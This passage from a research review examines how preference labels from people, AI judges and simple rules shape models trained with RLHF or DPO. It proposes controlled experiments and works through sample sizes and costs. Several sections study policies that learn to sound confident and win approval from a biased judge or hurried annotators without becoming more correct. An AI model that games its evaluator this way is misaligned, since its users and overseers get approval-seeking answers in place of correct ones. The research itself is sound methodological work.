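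Wu also reports that models dropped their first preference more easily when it was weak. But the paper classed a preference as weak if it went against the human label, not if the model was unsure, so the finding is that models were more likely to drop choices that annotators had not shared.

The 91.4% is not an error rate for AI labels, because in ordinary labelling nobody argues with the judge after it has answered, and a model may reasonably reconsider when two answers are nearly equal. The result matters most where a judge reads text that could sway it, such as a user's opinion in the prompt or self-praise in an answer. Most of the fifteen models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates may be out of date.

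### Valid labels or only uniform ones

A judge model run without random sampling gives nearly the same label every time it is given the same prompt. This makes its labels easy for a reward model to fit, but not necessarily right. If nine people each mislabel 25% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong on about 5% of pairs. But an AI judge that mislabels 20% of pairs and repeats its labels exactly will still be wrong on 20% after labeling each pair nine times.

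*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as coming from a distorted version of human preferences. Correcting for the distortion produced better-aligned models than mixing human and AI labels, which suggests that AI labels are systematically biased and not just human labels with less noise.

The same distortion can affect the final evaluation. If the judge model and the model that supplied the labels both rate confident answers more highly, a policy trained on those labels will learn to sound confident and the judge will score it well. A policy trained on human labels could get a lower score even if it serves people better. The win rate then measures how well the policy learned the judge's standard, as in Gao and colleagues' noise experiments, where one reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues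 used Claude to judge models trained on GPT-4o's labels. This avoids having GPT-4o judge models trained on its own preferences, but any preferences it shares with Claude can still bias the results.

A judge does not always strongly favour models trained on its own preferences. Yeh and Li used the same version of GPT-4o to clean labels and to judge the results, so a strong bias of this kind should have given cleaning with GPT-4o the highest win-or-tie rate. It did not have the highest rate on any of the four datasets, and on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 it did worse than removing the labels that most of the reward models rejected.

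Human judges are the best check, but few of these studies used them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gave the same comparisons between a trained model and its starting point to four AI judges and a group of people. By majority vote, the AI judges had the trained model winning 63.3% of comparisons and losing 13.3%, while the people had it winning 50.7% and losing 8.7%. People called far more pairs ties, but when they picked a winner, they chose the trained model 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI judges. In this small test with non-experts, the AI judges overstated how often the training made a noticeable difference but were right that people preferred the trained model.

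## Experiments that would decide between the accounts

Few experiments so far have changed only the labels, repeated the training several times and asked people to judge the results. Four experiments that did all three could settle much of the dispute. In each experiment, researchers would train copies of one SFT model, using a different set of labels in each arm.

| Experiment | Arms | Kept the same | Main measures |
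|---|---|---|---|
| Label sources | Labels from many annotators, one consistent annotator, an AI model, a "longer answer wins" rule, and coin tosses | Starting model, answer pairs, algorithm, number of labels, KL distance | Which model's answers new judges prefer; correctness where answers are known |
| Consistency | One label per pair from consistent annotators, one from inconsistent annotators, and three from inconsistent annotators | Starting model, answer pairs, algorithm, KL distance | As above |
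| Opposed standards | Labels from two groups that want different things, and labels from the length rule | Starting model, answer pairs, algorithm, number of labels, KL distance | Which model's answers each group prefers on new kinds of prompt |
| Time limits | Labels from annotators in a hurry, from the same annotators without a limit, and from an answer key | As above, plus the text that annotators and reward models can see | Correctness; approval from hurried and unhurried judges |

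### Five sources of labels

In the label-source experiment, the SFT model writes two answers to each of perhaps 10,000 prompts, and the arms differ only in who or what picks the winner. Careful judges then compare the model trained on labels from a length rule with the model trained on many people's labels. The surface-feature account predicts a near tie, while the preference account predicts that the model trained on people's labels will clearly win.

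Training on a single annotator's labels tests whether people share preferences. One person's labels conflict less than a crowd's, so a reward model can fit them more easily. If most people want the same things, strangers should like the resulting language model at least as much as one trained on the crowd's labels. If tastes differ, it will mainly suit the annotator. Training a separate model for each of several annotators would guard against picking someone unusual.

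AI labels are informative only where they differ from human ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled a set of pairs that people had verified. AI labels alone matched the verified labels on 75% of objective tasks and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The human and AI arms are therefore most likely to differ on subjective prompts, and researchers should report those results separately.

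The selection account predicts that no arm will solve problems that the starting model still fails after many attempts. Testing this only requires sampling the starting model repeatedly. If the approval account is right, the model trained on many people's labels should gain more in approval than in correctness.

Researchers should measure the KL distance and compare the models at several distances chosen beforehand, because using the same β in every arm would not keep the distance equal. β can also have unexpected effects. Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β reduced the change in a model's stances under PPO but allowed larger changes under DPO. The coin-toss arm also needs several independent draws of labels.

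The choice of starting model also matters, because some models improve under almost any reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that random rewards help when the prompts are narrow and the model already tends to answer them correctly, and do harm when the prompts are broad. It gives OLMo 3 as an example of a model that doesn't improve artificially. Gupta and Joshi point out that studies of random rewards are hard to compare because they use different prompts, models and settings, and that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. The label-source experiment should therefore use broad, newly written prompts and at least two families of models, including OLMo 3.

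Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, come close to one of these comparisons, though without human labels. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems, preferring solutions in which the model's uncertainty followed a certain pattern. The trained model averaged 1.25 points higher across four benchmarks than a control trained with random preferences. But the control's pairs were two correct solutions drawn at random, whereas the main experiment paired the solutions that scored highest and lowest on the uncertainty pattern. The gain could therefore come from the choice of solutions as well as from the labels.

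Their supervised comparison is cleaner because both arms imitated the same solutions and differed only in how much weight each solution received. The weighted version scored 1.93 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.44). That interval comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

### Consistent and inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Researchers could test this by asking annotators to judge some pairs of responses twice, days apart, and dividing the annotators into two groups by how often they repeat their choices. Both groups would then label the same new pairs for training reward models.

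Sorting annotators by consistency is better than sorting individual labels. People repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, so keeping only the repeated labels would also select the easiest pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly kept only the 291 comparisons in which participants had called one answer "much better". Its reward model predicted 72.8% of these preferences, but this result can't show whether training on consistent labels works better, because clear preferences are also easier to predict.

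The preference account makes an exact prediction here. Suppose annotators have firm preferences but slip at random at a rate e. They repeat a choice with probability a = 1 − 2e(1 − e), and each label is worth (1 − 2e)² clean ones. These two formulas combine to give

value of a label = 2a − 1

If the consistent group repeats 74% of its choices and the inconsistent group 59%, each label from the consistent group is worth 0.48 of a clean label and each from the inconsistent group 0.18. It should then take nearly three labels from inconsistent annotators to match one from a consistent annotator, so one arm collects three. If that arm still does worse than the consistent group's, the inconsistency isn't just random slips. The annotators may have no preference and be following a default such as length.

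On the surface-feature account, consistent annotators may even make the model wordier, because they can easily repeat a habit of choosing the longer answer. On the approval account, they will approve the same wrong answers each time, so filtering won't improve correctness. No prediction follows from the selection account alone.

Testing the effect of rewording the annotators' instructions requires a separate comparison. Researchers could ask half the annotators to choose the "more helpful" answer and the other half to choose the one that "assists the user more effectively", two wordings that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as equivalent. If models trained on the two wordings differ more than models from repeated runs with one wording do, the wording has influenced what the models learned.

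Researchers can't recruit consistent annotators by background. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. They recommend giving each annotator 15 to 20 repeated items, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat. That many repeats is enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 75% has a margin of error of plus or minus 19 percentage points, and with 60 repeats the margin is still 11 points.

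Existing datasets were mostly built for other purposes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses four datasets with at least two independent annotators per answer, though in one the "annotators" are reward models. Such data don't show whether the same person would make the same choice again.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested filtering ratings by rater agreement. They collected ratings of 1,761 chatbot answers from 1,095 people, with about three raters per answer, and trained models with DPO on different subsets. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, while training only on unanimous ratings reduced it by 3.9. They conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. However, raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was much smaller. The smaller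 quantity of data may not fully explain the gap, because averaging the ratings into one label per answer worked almost as well as keeping them all. Training each arm on the same number of labels would settle the question.

### Two groups with opposed standards

To test whether a model carries a standard over to new kinds of prompt, researchers could use a questionnaire to recruit people who want a chatbot to recommend a choice and people who want it to set out the options and let them choose. Both groups would label the same pairs of answers on topics such as travel and shopping, with the two answers in each pair matched for length and format. The researchers would then train one model on each group's labels and test both models on questions about health and careers.

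New judges from both groups would compare the two models' answers directly. If one model is simply better, both groups will prefer it. A difference between the groups would be evidence of a learned standard, for example if the first group's judges preferred their group's model in 52% of comparisons and the second group's judges preferred that same model in 48%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,450 judgements from each group.

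If the models learn a standard from the labels, each should do better with its own group on the new topics. The surface-feature account predicts little difference, because the responses in each training pair did not differ in length or format. The selection account is also consistent with each model doing better with its own group, since training may have picked out a decisive or a neutral character. If that account is right, a prompt describing the group's wishes should produce much the same behaviour in the starting model. To test the approval account, the researchers would add factual questions that one group often gets wrong and check whether that group's model repeats the mistakes.

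Bhatia and colleagues did part of this with their reversed artificial labels, but they tested the models on the same topics. Ali and colleagues used real groups of raters. Models trained on liberal raters' judgements scored about five points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' judgements, and the gap between white and Black raters was about the same, with models trained on white raters' judgements scoring higher. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. When models were trained on ratings of one quality, the choice of rater group had no significant effect on the other.

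These differences are weaker evidence of opposed values than they seem. The groups differed more in strictness than in what they wanted. Men, for instance, rated the same kinds of answer less toxic than women did. Raters also disagreed widely within each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so the study doesn't show whether members of each group would prefer the model trained on their group's ratings.

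*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) started with 200 preferences about hiring and changed those that went against gender stereotypes with a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. It then tested the resulting models on new hiring cases and on film recommendations. Mixing two groups' labels in similar steps would show how large a minority must be before it affects the model, and whether the effect reaches new topics at the same size.

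### Hurried and unhurried annotators

The time-limit experiment would use questions with known answers that take several minutes to check. Each annotator would judge some response pairs within one minute and others without a limit, and every pair would be labeled under both conditions. The reward model's input must also include any passage the question depends on, which the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues left out.

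Counting labeling errors before training would show whether hurried annotators pick the right answer more than half the time when the wrong one sounds more confident. If they don't, collecting more labels won't help.

The preference account predicts that training on hurried labels will improve correctness more slowly than training on unhurried ones, and that extra labels will make up the difference. The approval account predicts that hurried judges will increasingly approve of the model trained on hurried labels while its correctness stalls, and that unhurried judges will not share their approval. If the surface-feature account is right, hurried labels should also produce longer and more heavily formatted answers. The selection account predicts that correctness can rise only as far as the starting model's best attempts, even when training uses the answer key.

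Wen and colleagues compared flawed rewards with correct ones, but they didn't vary how much time annotators had. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure makes annotators rely on superficial features, and advise checking unusually fast responses. An experiment that varied annotators' time would measure how much of that effect reaches the model.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose two models are equally good except that judges prefer one of them 52% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect this is

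n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as the test's power. The 0.02 is the distance from an even split, and halving it quadruples the required sample size.

Published comparisons are usually much smaller. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty, using 32 prompts per dataset. Yeh and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare models trained on cleaned labels with models trained on the original ones, and Singhal and colleagues used 500 for their length experiment.

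| Comparisons | Margin of error | Win rate detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±17 points | 75% | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 64% | 7% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 56.3% | 15% |
| 4,900 | ±1.4 points | 52% | 80% |

A difference between two win rates is harder to detect, because both are uncertain. On one dataset, Singhal and colleagues' learned reward won 58% of comparisons with the SFT model and the length reward won 56%. To tell these apart with independent samples, each arm needs

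n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.02² ≈ 9,600

With 500 prompts per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about six points. The result is therefore compatible with the learned reward being anywhere from four points worse to eight points better. An experiment of this size would detect a real two-point difference only about 10% of the time.

Using the same prompts in both arms reduces the number of prompts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being easier for both models. If the two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls from 9,600 prompts to about 4,800.

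Comparing the two trained models directly is better still. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trained model that beats the SFT model 58% of the time should win about 52% of direct comparisons with one that beats it 56% of the time. Detecting that difference from 50% takes about 4,900 judgements, a quarter of the 19,200 needed to compare each trained model with the SFT model on independent samples.

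Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, prefers 90% power, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 4,900 to about 6,600. Lee also stresses that failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal. This matters for the surface-feature account, which predicts that the human-label and length-rule arms will be nearly equal. Showing that the true win rate is within two points of 50% takes about 5,400 comparisons, even if the models are exactly equal.

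These figures exclude ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports a human check on 150 prompts in which about 41% of the majority verdicts were ties. At that rate, 4,900 decisive judgements require about 8,300 in total.

Repeated judgements by one person also give less information than the same number of judgements by different people. If 100 people each judge 49 pairs, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of only 0.02, the 4,900 judgements give about as much precision as 2,500 independent ones. The same problem arises when several test questions share a passage. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

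### Training runs, judges and a fixed plan

More judgements can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose a model's win rate varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many judgements are collected. Detecting a two-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7, so each arm needs at least four runs even with unlimited judgements. With eight runs per arm, each arm needs about 19,000 judgements in total, twice as many as it would need if the seed had no effect. Chittepu and colleagues based their confidence intervals on six seeds, and Chen and colleagues averaged six runs when they compared models trained on random rewards.

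The judges should be people who supplied no training labels, because those who did may favour the arm that shares their habits, as an AI judge might favour the arm trained on AI labels. Correctness on questions with known answers needs a separate score, because approval can rise when correctness does not. Answers to these questions can be checked automatically, so sampling several per question is an easy way to make the score more precise. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the score's variance.

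A plan fixed in advance stops researchers from choosing the most flattering comparison. Five arms allow ten pairwise tests. If the researchers divide the 5% significance level among all ten tests, each test needs about 8,300 decisive judgements instead of 4,900. If they name three tests beforehand, each needs about 6,500.

Such corrections can change published rankings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a general-knowledge benchmark and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, presents a single statistical model that handles several arms, shared questions and groups of related questions.

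The plan should also specify when training stops. Choosing the version with the lowest training loss isn't safe, because *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal for studying stressed annotators is a good example. Before collecting any data, they state five predictions and the effect size that would count for an initial audit.

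### Cost and access to data

Human judgement is likely to be the largest expense for experiments on small models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants $14 an hour for a session of about half an hour with 15 comparisons, or roughly 47 cents per comparison. Three planned tests in the label-source experiment would need about 33,000 judgements, including ties, which would cost around $16,000 at that rate. Lambert estimates that a professional preference label costs one to ten dollars, which would raise the total to between $33,000 and $330,000. Allowing for seeds and repeated judges would require more judgements and increase these costs.

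Collecting the training labels costs less. At two minutes a pair, the single annotator would need about eight working weeks to label 10,000 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget, but ranking annotators properly would take more repeats. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) suggests generating many answers cheaply and paying people to label only the most informative pairs. This would work for the label-source experiment if every arm used the same pairs, but the results would apply only to pairs chosen this way.

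University researchers could run all four experiments on open models by collecting new labels, since existing public data are rarely enough. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets don't reliably identify their annotators and usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. AI developers and their labelling contractors can record these details more easily, and only the developers can repeat the experiments on their largest models.
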